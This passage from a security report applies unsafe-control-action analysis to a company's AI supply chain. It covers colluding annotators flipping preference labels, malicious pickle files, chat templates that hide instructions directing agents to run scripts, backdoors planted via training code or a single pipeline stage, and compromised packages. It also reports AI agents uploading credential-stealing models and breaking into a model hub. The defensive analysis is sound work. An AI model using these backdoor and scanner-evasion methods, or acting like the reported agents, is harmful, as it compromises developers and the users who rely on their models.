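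A vetted annotator may also sell their account. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts for Outlier (owned by Scale AI), CrowdGen, Prolific and similar platforms. Briefly's *AI training is booming*, citing a Business Insider investigation, reports that at least 100 Facebook groups offered accounts and that about 40 of those groups have since been removed. The vendors prohibit these sales and try to block them.

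An attacker could also corrupt labels by changing the instructions given to annotators. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* recounts how Business Insider found 85 Scale AI project documents open to anyone with the link, including confidential instruction manuals for Google. Outsiders could edit some of the files. A false instruction in a manual could lead hundreds of honest annotators to give wrong labels at once. Vendors also suffer ordinary breaches. Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that the vendor Mercor lost its business with Meta because of one.

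Developers increasingly replace some of these people with language models that act as judges. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on pairs of responses built to expose biases, such as favouring flattery. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39 per cent of evaluations. That figure would probably be lower on ordinary pairs, but an AI judge repeats the same bias in every label it issues.

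The table lists what a developer like the server company can see of each controller.

| Controller | What the developer sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor hired directly | Identity, every choice, time per task | Motive, and whether someone else is at the keyboard |
| Vendor's annotator | Finished choices, an agreement figure | Identity, pay, the instructions in force that day |
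| User of the deployed model | Account, prompt, rating | Identity, and how many accounts one person has |
| AI judge | Every choice, often with a written reason | What its own training data contained |

### Unsafe control actions for labels

The numbering below starts at 13 so that each UCA keeps the number of its constraint.

| UCA | Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Security constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
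| UCA-13 | Withheld | The annotator skips a comparison when few others cover the deletion of customer data | H-1 | SC-13: The supplier must deliver a minimum number of comparisons for each kind of risky command |
| UCA-14 | Given | The annotator prefers a response when its commands would harm a customer | H-1 | SC-14: No comparison may enter training with a harmful response marked as better |
| UCA-15 | Given | The annotator prefers a refusal when the maintenance is safe and necessary | H-4 | SC-15: No comparison may enter training with a needless refusal marked as better |
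| UCA-16 | Given too early | The annotator chooses before seeing what the commands do, when their harm is not obvious from the text | H-1 | SC-16: The annotator must see both responses run on a practice server before choosing |
| UCA-17 | Kept up too long | The annotator keeps following a guideline after the company has found that it rewards harmful commands | H-1 | SC-17: The supplier must stop work under a withdrawn guideline within a set time, and the company must discard the affected labels |
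| UCA-18 | Stopped too soon | The annotator stops rating responses for a new type of server when the reward model still ranks harmful ones highly | H-1 | SC-18: Labelling must continue until the reward model passes a test on each supported type of server |

If a vetted annotator sells their account and the buyer does the labeling, there is no UCA if the box in the diagram represents the vetted annotator, who issued no label. The same is true when a supplier employee changes choices in the finished file. SC-19 covers both cases by requiring the preference dataset to contain exactly the choices that vetted annotators made.

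SC-16 would cost money because the company would have to run every pair of responses. It would also make deliberate flips easier to recognise, because a labeller could no longer claim that a harmful command looked fine on the page.

### Three checks against a colluding minority

SC-14 is the hardest of these constraints to enforce. Vendors usually rely on agreement checks, hidden control questions and limits per annotator. Suppose the company buys 40,000 comparisons from 400 annotators, each of whom writes 100 prompts and ranks the responses. If 20 annotators collude to put a trigger in all their prompts and mark the harmful response as better, they flip 2,000 pairs, or 5 per cent of the data.

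For an agreement check, the company separates writing from ranking, as Rando and Tramèr suggest, and sends each pair to three annotators chosen at random. The majority decides. Each vote has a 5 per cent chance of coming from a colluder, so the chance that colluders outvote an honest annotator is

$$3(0.05)^2(0.95)+(0.05)^3=0.7\%.$$

The colluders win about 15 of the 2,000 prompts with the trigger. The other 1,985 or so now carry correct labels, which train the model to ignore the trigger. Honest annotators also make mistakes, but these fall equally on prompts with and without the trigger. This protection requires three times as many labels.

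Voting overrides the colluders but doesn't identify them. Each annotator now ranks 300 pairs, about 15 of which contain the trigger. If honest annotators disagree with the accepted answer a quarter of the time, each does so 75 times on average, compared with about 83 times for a colluder. Roughly 60 of the 380 honest annotators would also disagree at least 83 times by chance.

The calculation also depends on the random assignment. If annotators can pick their own tasks, three colluders can choose the same pair and agree perfectly.

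Hidden control questions are comparisons with known answers that the supplier mixes into the work. They catch careless annotators well. Someone who answers one question in ten wrongly has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one of ten control questions wrong. But colluding annotators pass every control question, because they lie only when they see the trigger. The company doesn't know what the trigger is, so it can't put it in a control question.

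Checking the real data afterwards works better. If trusted staff re-rank 100 random pairs from the original 40,000, they have a 99 per cent chance of drawing at least one of the 2,000 flipped pairs. With only 200 flipped pairs, they need to re-rank about 600 for a 95 per cent chance. Drawing a flipped pair helps only if the staff treat a preference for a plainly dangerous command as a warning rather than as ordinary disagreement.

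A limit of 100 comparisons per annotator caps each account at 0.25 per cent of the data. An attacker then needs 20 accounts to reach 5 per cent, but only two to reach the 0.5 per cent that corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward models. Since accounts are for sale, the limit has to apply to verified people rather than to accounts. The limit for user ratings would have to be far below 100, because 100 were enough for the attack in Hillel and colleagues' experiment.

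Automatic filters on the finished dataset are a weak substitute for these checks. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried filters based on the model's internal representations, its gradients and its loss on each pair, and none reliably found the flips. One version caught 60 per cent of the carefully selected flips but missed most of the random ones.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes a way to limit the damage from flipped labels without finding them. The method removes, or gives less weight to, the $K$ pairs whose labels would move the model most if flipped. Its guarantee holds for any set of up to $K$ flips, including flips by the supplier's own staff, but it covers only the simplified linear models, and the company has to guess $K$. Even without an attack, the method loses honest data. This may well include the clearest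 contrasts between a safe command and a dangerous one, because the method removes the pairs whose two responses differ most.

Majority voting helps only when the voters can fail independently. If the company replaces its three annotators with three copies of one AI judge, a backdoor in the judge controls all three votes, and measured agreement remains perfect. If the company downloaded the judge from a model hub, it would be relying on whoever trained the judge for its preference labels.

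## Malicious and trojaned weights from model hubs and registries

The server company builds its agent on open weights that the model engineer downloads from a hub (CA-3). Loading the file may run an outsider's code in the development environment (H-2). Even if it doesn't, the network stored in the file may have a backdoor (H-1).

People often call both of these "malicious models", but few defences work against both. Code in the file can harm the company within seconds of loading, while a backdoor in the neural network does nothing until the agent encounters its trigger on a customer's server, possibly months later.

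### Why loading a model can run code

To share a trained model, a program saves it to a file, a step called serialization, and another program later rebuilds the model from that file. Most machine-learning software uses Python, whose built-in serialization format, pickle, can store almost any Python object as instructions for rebuilding it. Hugging Face runs the largest model hub, and its documentation page *Pickle Scanning* explains that some of these instructions import functions and others call them. Whoever writes the file therefore chooses which functions run on the computer of the engineer who loads it.

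Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in 2022. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes its security to how little it can express, since a file encodes only weight values and the loader needs very few operations to read them. This stops code in the file from running but does not protect against a backdoor in the network, because the backdoor also consists of weight values, which the loader restores exactly.

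In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues still found pickle files in 44.9 per cent of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. Many repositories offer both pickle and safetensors files. According to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025), 95.7 per cent of safetensors adoptions came from an automatic conversion tool, and 98.7 per cent of repositories kept their old PyTorch files after adopting safetensors. An engineer who picks a repository because it offers safetensors may still load the pickle copy.

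Since late 2024, PyTorch, the most widely used training library, has by default used a restricted loader that lets a pickle file call only functions on an approved list. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15.4 per cent had a model this loader would reject. Some libraries switch the restriction off so that their own models will load, and an engineer using one may believe the safeguard is still on.

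Other formats have similar problems. The Keras library, for example, lets developers store custom functions inside a model. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, report that newer versions of Keras have a safe mode but still load older files in the vulnerable way.

A repository can also include its own Python code, which the loading software runs if the engineer allows it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the security firm JFrog caught an AI agent uploading models with code designed to steal credentials in November 2026. One had no weights, and the hub gave no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victims. Safetensors would not have helped, because the code ran before the loader read any weights.

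### How common malicious files are

Published counts differ enormously because they measure different things. In *4M Models Scanned*, Protect AI, a vendor that scans files for Hugging Face, counts anything that looks unsafe or suspicious, including code that may be harmless. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, loaded and ran newly uploaded models and recorded what each did to the computer. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned every public repository and reported malicious files in GGUF, a format popular for running language models on a personal computer.

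| Source | Period | Examined | Found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | To April 2025 | 1.41 million repositories | 51,700 models with a suspicious feature | 3.7% |
| Ali and Case | March to May 2026 | 105,000 new models | 41 malicious models | 0.04% |
| Düzgün | November 2026 | 3.27 million repositories | 5 malicious GGUF models | 0.00015% |

Only two of Ali and Case's 41 malicious models were real-world malware. They kept scanning until August and found 105 more malicious models among another 224,164, of which two were real-world malware. In total, four of about 329,000 models were real-world malware, or one in 82,000. They found no malicious models among 40,000 on two other hubs, ModelScope and Kaggle.

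These rates are reassuring for an engineer who imports a few well-known models, but they are little help in estimating the risk from an attacker who targets a particular company. All three counts cover only harmful software, so they don't measure how many models on the hub have backdoored weights.

One of the real samples was disguised as a language model that should have had about 300 megabytes of weights, but its weights file was only 10 kilobytes. Users downloaded it 108 times over three days, and none of the hub's scanners detected it, although simply comparing the file size with the model's description would have exposed it.

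### What hub scanners miss

Hugging Face scans every file for malware whenever someone changes a repository (Hugging Face, *Malware Scanning*). A separate scan lists the functions a pickle file would import and highlights suspicious ones. The company also uses outside scanners because attackers can exploit formats other than pickle (Hugging Face, *Third-party scanner*).

The hub's documentation warns that its pickle scan isn't foolproof. In *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits describes uploading a malicious test file that the hub's scanners did not detect.

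Ali and Case compared four static scanners, which read a file without running it, on their 41 malicious models. The scanners caught 29, 56, 80 and 93 per cent of them. The comparison favours their own tool, ModelShield, because they had used it to select the models.

A fairer test used 84 malicious and 252 benign models that Kellas and colleagues had collected. ModelShield flagged only 47 of the malicious models, with no false alarms. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, caught 79 but also flagged 16 benign models. Another static scanner caught 82 but raised 91 false alarms. Of the 37 malicious models ModelShield missed, 23 did nothing harmful when they ran. Some only printed a message, for example. Nine more needed software or an operating system that the test machine lacked. An attacker could evade ModelShield in a similar way, with code that waits for conditions found only on the victim's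 machine.

False alarms also weaken control. In a sample of 10,000 hub models, the static scanners together flagged 565, and manual inspection confirmed eight of those as malicious. An engineer who sees about 70 false warnings for every true one will probably start to ignore all of them.

### Instructions hidden in a chat template

Some attacks use a model's chat template, without running code on loading or changing the weights. The template, which usually comes with a language model, is a small program that arranges the user's messages into the model's input text. Düzgün found templates that added instructions the user never saw. Some of these instructions directed an agent with command-line access to download and run a script. The server company gives its agent this access. In another campaign, the attacker hid a Windows trojan in the unused end of two model files and changed the templates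 only later, so that the model's replies would ask users to run a command that unpacked the trojan.

Models stored as safetensors have the same kind of template in a separate file. The company should therefore approve the weights, template, settings and code of each import as one package.

Hugging Face disabled all five repositories, but that doesn't remove copies hosted elsewhere. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found an identical copy of one file still available on Ollama, another site that distributes models.

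### Names that change hands

Developers usually fetch a model by a name that combines the publisher's account name and the model's name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) found that anyone could register an account name after its owner had deleted it.

 If the old name still appears in a company's code, the next download fetches whatever the new owner has uploaded.

When a publisher transfers a model to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name, so existing downloads keep working. If the publisher then deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the redirect stops and users who request the old name get the stranger's model without noticing any interruption.

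Saraf and Balassiano demonstrated the attack on two cloud services that offer Hugging Face models in their own catalogues, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They registered abandoned names, uploaded their own models and gained access to the environments where the services ran them. Google now scans daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocks their deployment. Any company that identifies a model by name alone is still vulnerable. Saraf and Balassiano found reusable names in thousands of open-source projects.

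This problem on model hubs resembles that of the lapsed domains in Carlini and colleagues' work on image datasets. In both cases, someone approved the content behind a name, and the name later led to different content.

A repository's popularity is weak evidence of who published it. Claw Times reports that the security firm HiddenLayer examined a fake OpenAI repository with 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. Most of the accounts that liked it appeared to be automatically generated, and the download count may also have been inflated.

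### Backdoors in the network

Research on backdoored networks goes back to *BadNets*, published by Gu and colleagues in 2017. They trained a network to recognise American traffic signs and planted a backdoor that made it read a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign had a small yellow square on it. They then retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs, and the trigger still reduced the new network's accuracy by 25 per cent on average.

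The backdoor survived because developers who adapt a network often keep its early layers, which detect shapes and textures, and retrain only the later ones. If the early layers have learned to detect the trigger, the adapted network keeps that detector. The server company does something similar when it fine-tunes imported weights, so it can't assume that its own training will remove a backdoor left by the publisher.

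Hubs also distribute modified and partial models, which give an attacker other places to put a backdoor.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a base model's behaviour. In LoRA, the form of fine-tuning that Nief and colleagues used, the adapted layer has weights

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $W$ is the base model's weight matrix and $B$ and $A$ are two much thinner matrices. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, the adapter adds about 131,000 numbers to a matrix of 16.8 million, or 0.8 per cent. Few as they are, these numbers gave models in Nief and colleagues' experiments a preference for a particular animal, so checking only the base model could miss a planted trait. The engineer has to approve each adapter as a separate import.

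Developers also merge models by combining the changes that different people made to the same base. With equal weighting, the merged model is

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Delta_i,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the base and $\Delta_i$ is the change in the $i$-th model. If one of four models has a backdoor, merging cuts the attacker's change to a quarter of its size, which may be too weak to work. An attacker who expects the merge could make the change four times larger to compensate. A network's behaviour doesn't scale neatly with its weights, so this arithmetic can't predict the attack success rate, but it does show that merging with clean models is no guarantee of safety.

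Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. If it rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of 0.5, a weight of 0.249 becomes 0, while 0.251 becomes 0.5. Two models that behave almost identically at full precision can therefore behave differently after rounding. Smith and Ingram cite attacks on language models and object detectors in which quantization is the trigger. The publisher's model passes its tests, and the harmful behaviour appears after the user quantizes it. The company therefore needs to test the quantized version it will deploy, even if the full-precision version has passed.

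An attacker can also put a backdoor in the computation graph, the list of operations that turns an input into an output. Some formats store this graph along with the weights. The attacker can add operations that detect a trigger and change the output, without altering the original weights. Fine-tuning adjusts weights, so it can leave the added operations in place. Protect AI's scanner checks for such backdoors in ONNX and TensorFlow's SavedModel formats. They are easier to detect than backdoors in the weights because an inspector can read the operations one by one.

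### The registry as a controller

Once the engineer has imported a model, the company's training and deployment jobs fetch it from the internal registry. Each job specifies a name, such as "approved base model", and the registry determines which file the job receives, so it makes sense to draw the registry as a controller. Its process model is a table that links names to files. If an entry is wrong, every job that uses that name gets the wrong file, even though all the software works properly.

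For each version, the company's registry should record:

- a digital fingerprint of every file in the package, including the chat template
- the source, and the person who imported it
- the earlier versions and adapters that went into it
- the test results and the name of whoever approved it

The registry also needs a record of every change to names, such as "current", that point to model versions. Suppose "current" points to version 7 and someone changes it to version 4, which has a known flaw. A check for altered files finds nothing because no file has changed, yet the next deployment sends customers the flawed version. Anyone who can change where the name points can therefore control which version is deployed, so the company should restrict that permission to the release manager and require a second person's approval for each change.

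An attacker may also replace a model file before the registry reads it. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) describes how researchers did this in the gap of about 2.5 seconds between the owner's upload and the read by Google's Vertex AI service. The upload software checked that the storage existed but not who owned it, so it placed the file in storage that belonged to the researchers. The owner uploaded a sound model and issued no unsafe control action. Google completed its fix in April 2026.

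The registry also determines how well the company can respond to a bad import. Suppose the company trains three products from one base model and makes two quantized versions of each. A single download has produced nine files, and the company may also have built its reward model or AI judge on the same base. If the publisher later reports a problem, the company needs the registry to identify all of them. Without a record of which versions came from which import, it might replace the base model but leave the models derived from it running on customers' servers.

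### What a model signature proves

A publisher can sign a model by computing a fingerprint of its files and encrypting that fingerprint with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly these files.

 Hugging Face's documentation draws the same limit for signed changes on its hub, which guarantee a file's origin but not its safety.

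| Event | Does checking the signature expose it? |
|---|---|
| Someone alters the file on the hub | Yes |
| A stranger takes over the publisher's account name | Yes, if the company checks against the original publisher's key |
| Someone swaps the file on its way into the registry | Yes, if the registry checks the copy it stores |
| Someone changes the chat template | Only if the signature covers the template |
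| A thief signs a file with the publisher's stolen key | No |
| The publisher unknowingly trained on poisoned data | No |
| The publisher planted a backdoor | No |

A signature is also useful if an attacker breaks into the hub itself. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion in July 2026 in which an autonomous AI agent system got in through a malicious dataset and reached several internal clusters. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI later revealed that its own models were involved. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had altered any public models. A company that checked publishers' signatures could have detected such a change without relying on the hub, provided the publishers kept their keys elsewhere.

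The signature doesn't show how the model was trained. If 250 poisoned documents from the web gave a model a backdoor, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments, an honest publisher would sign the backdoored weights and the check would pass. Quantization also changes the file, so the publisher's signature no longer matches. Whoever quantized the model has to sign the new version, and the company then has to trust that person as well as the original publisher.

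### Constraints on importing weights

The table applies the UCA types to the model engineer's decision. The numbering resumes at 20. The two duration entries treat an import as ongoing because many pipelines fetch the model again each time they run.

| UCA | Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Security constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCA-20 | Withheld | The engineer does not import a corrected base model when the current one has a known harmful flaw | H-3 | SC-20: The engineer must import a corrected base model within a set time of its release |
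| UCA-21 | Given | The engineer imports a package when it contains an outsider's harmful code | H-2 | SC-21: No code from an outside package may run on a machine that can reach the company's data, weights or passwords |
| UCA-22 | Given | The engineer imports weights when the network contains a backdoor | H-1 | SC-22: The engineer must not import weights that contain a backdoor |
| UCA-23 | Given | The engineer imports a model by name when a stranger has taken over the account | H-1, H-2 | SC-23: The engineer must verify the publisher's signature or a trusted fingerprint before each import |
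| UCA-24 | Given too early | The engineer imports a package before the scans of its files have finished | H-2 | SC-24: The engineer must treat a missing scan result as a failure |
| UCA-25 | Kept up too long | The engineer keeps accepting a publisher's updates after the review of the original version has ended | H-1, H-2 | SC-25: Every update must pass the same review as a new import |
| UCA-26 | Stopped too soon | The engineer drops a sound base model after a scanner's false alarm, with no replacement | H-4 | SC-26: The engineer must investigate a warning before withdrawing a model that the agent depends on |

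The file swap and the moved name can both happen without a UCA by the engineer, so they need two more constraints. SC-27 requires the registry to deliver exactly the package the engineer approved. SC-28 allows a version name to change only if two authorised people approve.

The company can enforce SC-21 by accepting only safetensors files and refusing any repository that needs its own code to load. If an engineer needs a model that exists only as a pickle file, they can load it on an isolated machine with no passwords or network access, convert it to safetensors, copy out only the converted file, and delete the machine. This protects the development environment even if every scanner missed the malicious code.

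SC-24 matters on Hugging Face because a file with no scan badge may still be waiting for its scan, or its scan may have failed, according to the platform's documentation.

File checks can't enforce SC-22. The engineer can reduce the risk by importing fewer models, choosing publishers who document their training data, and refusing adapters and merged models of unknown origin. These measures limit whom the company has to trust, but it still depends on what the publishers it chooses knew about their own data.

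## Compromised frameworks, dependencies and training infrastructure

The server company's training engineer may launch a job (CA-4) with an approved dataset, sound base weights and reviewed scripts. The job also runs a training framework, which supplies the standard code for adjusting weights, and dozens of smaller packages written by people the company doesn't know. If an attacker has changed any of this software, or controls one of the machines running the job, the run can differ from the one the engineer ordered. The engineer has committed no UCA, so an analyst looks for this kind of attack under Thomas's third and fourth classes of scenario.

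Most of these packages come from PyPI, a public index of Python software. An installer, usually pip, takes a list of package names and downloads each package along with its dependencies, the other packages it needs. If the list gives no version numbers, pip downloads the newest version. In a control diagram, pip is therefore a controller whose process model contains only package names, versions and locations to search.

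### Incidents as control loops

In December 2022, pip installed the wrong package alongside PyTorch's nightly builds, which are unfinished versions published daily through PyTorch's own index. The builds depended on a package called torchtriton, and somebody uploaded a different package to PyPI under the same name. Smith and Ingram explain that pip gave PyPI priority, so engineers who correctly requested a nightly build also received the uploaded package. It copied user names, network addresses, files from home directories and environment variables, which often contain passwords. PyTorch (2022) warned everyone who had installed the build with pip on Linux between 25 and 30 December. According to Wiz (2022), the package's creator denied any malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. The accounts describe stolen data but don't mention any altered models.

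In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, which gives programs a single interface to more than 100 language models, through Trivy, a security scanner that ran in LiteLLM's build system. According to Akamai, attackers had stolen a Trivy access token around the end of February by exploiting a misconfigured workflow. The compromised scanner then exposed LiteLLM's upload token. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that on 24 March the attackers bypassed the build system and uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI. The code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and keys for logging in to other machines. Trend Micro reports that people noticed the malware because a bug made it keep starting new processes until the computer crashed.

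LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. The longer figure fits the download count better, since LiteLLM's average of about 1,700 installs a minute would produce only 68,000 in 40 minutes. At that average rate, the share of installs during PyPI's window that fetched a malicious version was

$$\frac{119{,}000}{152\times 1{,}700}\approx 46\%.$$

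PyPI concludes that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM's installs simply take the newest version available.

The incident closest to CA-4 came on 30 April 2026, when attackers uploaded two malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning, a training framework. Hopper's *Lightning Got Owned* (2026) notes that neither version matched a release in the project's public source code. Importing the framework in a training script was enough to run the malicious code. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* attributes the uploads to a compromised publisher account and adds that the malware published further infected packages. Lightning AI's advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-44484* (2026), describes credential-harvesting code and mentions no altered models. But the code ran inside the program that adjusts the model's weights, so it could have changed them.

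In October, LiteLLM suffered a second attack, this time through its own release process. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces it to a key that somebody accidentally published in May. Staff noticed and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October, an attacker used it to enter an experimental system for AI agents and found a token there that gave full owner access to LiteLLM's code repositories. From there the attacker took tokens belonging to two engineers.

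LiteLLM releases normally needed approval from an account locked to a physical device in the office. In the week of the attack, LiteLLM had let any two engineers trigger and approve a release, to speed up bug fixes. On 21 October the attacker pointed the release software at a malicious repository, triggered a release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's. The pipeline, which LiteLLM had strengthened after March, then built, signed and published the malware.

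Management committed a UCA by relaxing the rule, but Jensen and Wang note that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove it anyway. The server company's SC-28 requires two authorised people to approve a change of version name, but it has the same weakness if the registry only checks that two accounts approved. LiteLLM reported that the attack involved a search for tokens, especially those that give access to commercial language models, and reported no altered models.

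Attackers can also target the machines directly, without compromising a package. Ray, a system that distributes jobs across many computers, by default accepted jobs from anyone who could reach its control interface, because its developer expected customers to run it on a trusted network. The security firm Oligo reported in 2024 that attackers had spent about seven months exploiting Ray clusters exposed to the internet, mining cryptocurrency and collecting credentials. The attackers submitted the harmful jobs themselves, without the clusters' engineers launching anything unsafe. Oligo said this access also allowed attackers to tamper with models, but it did not document a case.

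| Incident | What the system relied on | Missing feedback | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch nightly, 2022 | A package name | Which index supplied the file | 25 to 30 December |
| Ray clusters, 2023–24 | Access to the network | Who sent each job | About seven months |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | An upload token | Whether the release came from the project's build system | 2 h 32 min, or about 40 min |
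| PyTorch Lightning, April 2026 | A publisher's account | Whether the release matched the source code | Removed the same day |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Two engineers' tokens | Whether two people had acted | 1 h 43 min on PyPI, 2 h 40 min as Docker images |

Other attacks follow the same pattern. In December 2024, attackers exploited the build workflow of Ultralytics, which makes image-recognition software, and shipped releases that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. LiteLLM reports that a May 2026 attack on more than 170 packages, mostly for JavaScript, included a malicious version of Mistral AI's Python package. In November, attackers hijacked Microsoft's package for building AI agents (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*). Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* found that the malware ran every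 time Python started and looked for passwords for cloud accounts and build systems.

### Why nobody has found an altered model

In all these cases, the known harm is stolen credentials, data or computing power. Such theft makes sense for criminals because they can sell a cloud password the same day, but they profit from a backdoored model only if it reaches the right user and someone supplies the trigger.

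However, the victims had little reason to check for altered models, so the absence of such models is weaker evidence than it looks. After the March attack, LiteLLM told users to replace their passwords, search for a particular file and find out which versions they had installed. Lightning AI told users to replace credentials, rebuild their systems and review their logs. Neither notice included advice to examine models trained while the malware was present. Malware that sends stolen passwords to an outside address also leaves traces in network records, whereas code that only made small changes to the weights would send nothing. Without the bug that crashed people's machines, such code might have gone unnoticed for much longer than two and a half hours.

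In these incidents, outsiders repeatedly ran code on systems used to build and train models, but there is no public evidence that they used this access to plant a backdoor.

If a password stolen from the server company gives write access to its training data or model registry, a thief could still use it months later to cause H-1. As far as the investigation shows, LiteLLM's leaked key went unused for more than four months. The company should therefore replace any leaked password and check everything written with it.

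### A backdoor from the training code

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov demonstrated the other half in 2021, in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*. They changed only the code that computes the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. As each batch of examples arrives, the changed code makes altered copies that contain a trigger and carry the attacker's labels. Training then reduces a combined loss,

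$$\ell=\alpha_0\,\ell_{\text{main}}+\alpha_1\,\ell_{\text{backdoor}},$$

where $\ell_{\text{main}}$ is the error on the genuine examples and $\ell_{\text{backdoor}}$ the error on the copies. The code adjusts the two weightings $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ as it goes, so that the model learns both tasks. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov called the attack blind because the attacker never sees the training data or the finished model.

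Researchers planted backdoors in image classifiers and in a program that rated film reviews. The review program learned to treat any review mentioning a certain name as positive. In another experiment, a model that counted the people in a photograph identified them instead when the backdoor's trigger was present.

In the bolt factory, this attack would leave all 10,000 pictures on disk genuine and correctly labelled. The green dots would exist only in the computer's memory, for a fraction of a second at a time. The dataset's fingerprint would match, so the pipeline would satisfy SC-12, and no inspection of the stored data would reveal the attack.

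Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed detecting the attack by comparing the sequence of operations in a training run with that of a trusted version, since the attack adds operations. This works only if the company has a trusted version. Their experiments used models far smaller than today's language models, and the attacker had to know roughly what task the code would be used for.

### A backdoor from one machine

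Developers often split a language model across several machines because it doesn't fit on one. In pipeline parallelism, they cut its layers into consecutive stages, and each machine holds one stage and passes its intermediate results to the next. In decentralised training, the machines belong to different people.

Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, tested what one dishonest participant could do while the others fine-tuned a model on conversations about finance. They divided a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model into four stages and gave the attacker the second. From that position, the attacker could not read the training text or the model's answers, or add data.

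Before the shared run, the attacker took a private copy of the same base model and trained only its second stage, so that the model would answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attacker recorded how much each weight changed, then added these changes to the real second stage in small steps during the shared run. The model's error on held-out finance examples was almost the same as in a clean run, so the other participants would have seen nothing unusual.

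The fine-tuned model responded unsafely to 20 per cent of harmful requests without the attack, and to 94 per cent with the attack and the trigger. After Ersoy and colleagues gave the model additional safety training, the backdoor still worked on more than 60 per cent of the requests. When the attacker had added the whole change at the start instead of in instalments, the same safety training erased it.

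The experiment used one small model and one fine-tuning dataset, and another language model judged which answers were safe. The attacker had to know the base model and exactly which layers the stage contained. Ersoy and colleagues argue that knowing the base model is normal in decentralised training, where participants share an open model, and that an attacker who didn't know the layers could prepare a change for every possible stage. They expect the attack to work on reinforcement learning too but did not test this, and they leave defences to later work.

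The server company trains on its own cluster and has no outside participants. But an intruder who controlled one of its machines would be in much the same position as an outside participant, and would probably find it easier to learn how the company had divided the model.

### Unsafe control actions for training jobs

The numbering resumes at 29. Only two of these entries concern what goes into the job, and the others depend on when the engineer launches or stops it.

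| UCA | Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Security constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCA-29 | Withheld | The engineer does not launch retraining when the deployed version learned from data the company now knows to be poisoned | H-3 | SC-29: The engineer must launch retraining on clean data within a set time |
| UCA-30 | Given | The engineer launches a job when its data, weights or code differ from the approved ones | H-1 | SC-30: A job must not start until the fingerprint of every input matches an approved one |
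| UCA-31 | Given | The engineer launches a job with passwords and internet access it does not need, when it includes outside packages | H-2 | SC-31: A job may have only the access its task requires |
| UCA-32 | Given too early | The engineer launches a job with a new package version before anyone has had time to detect malware in it | H-2 | SC-32: A new version must pass a waiting period, unless it is a reviewed security fix |
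| UCA-33 | Kept up too long | The engineer keeps a job running after learning that an attacker controls one of its packages or machines | H-1, H-2 | SC-33: The engineer must stop the job and quarantine everything it produced |
| UCA-34 | Stopped too soon | The engineer ends safety training early when the weights will go forward as a finished candidate | H-1 | SC-34: Weights from an unfinished run must not become a candidate version |

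None of these entries covers the attacks in the two experiments, so the system that carries out the job needs further constraints. SC-35 requires the run to execute exactly the code and packages the engineer specified. SC-36 allows only the approved training procedure to change the weights during a run. SC-37, added because of the Ray attacks, requires the cluster to accept jobs only from authorised engineers and scheduling programs.

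### Pinned packages and waiting periods

Developers pin a package by naming the exact version to install. PyPI recommends a lock file, which also records a hash of each file. A list of version numbers alone, such as the output of `pip freeze`, doesn't count as a lock because it doesn't identify the files' contents.

Pinned dependencies protected LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the software and everything it needs, from the March attack. A lock file would also have stopped the false torchtriton, because its fingerprint could not have matched the real one. But pinning defeats the purpose of nightly builds, which people install to get new code every day. A lock, like a dataset's hash, also gives no protection against a version that was malicious from the start.

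A waiting period helps with that case. PyPI suggests setting the installer to ignore anything published in the last few days, and gives three days as an example. A three-day wait would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM releases, because PyPI blocked each within hours. It might not have been enough in 2022, when the false package stayed up for more than three days.

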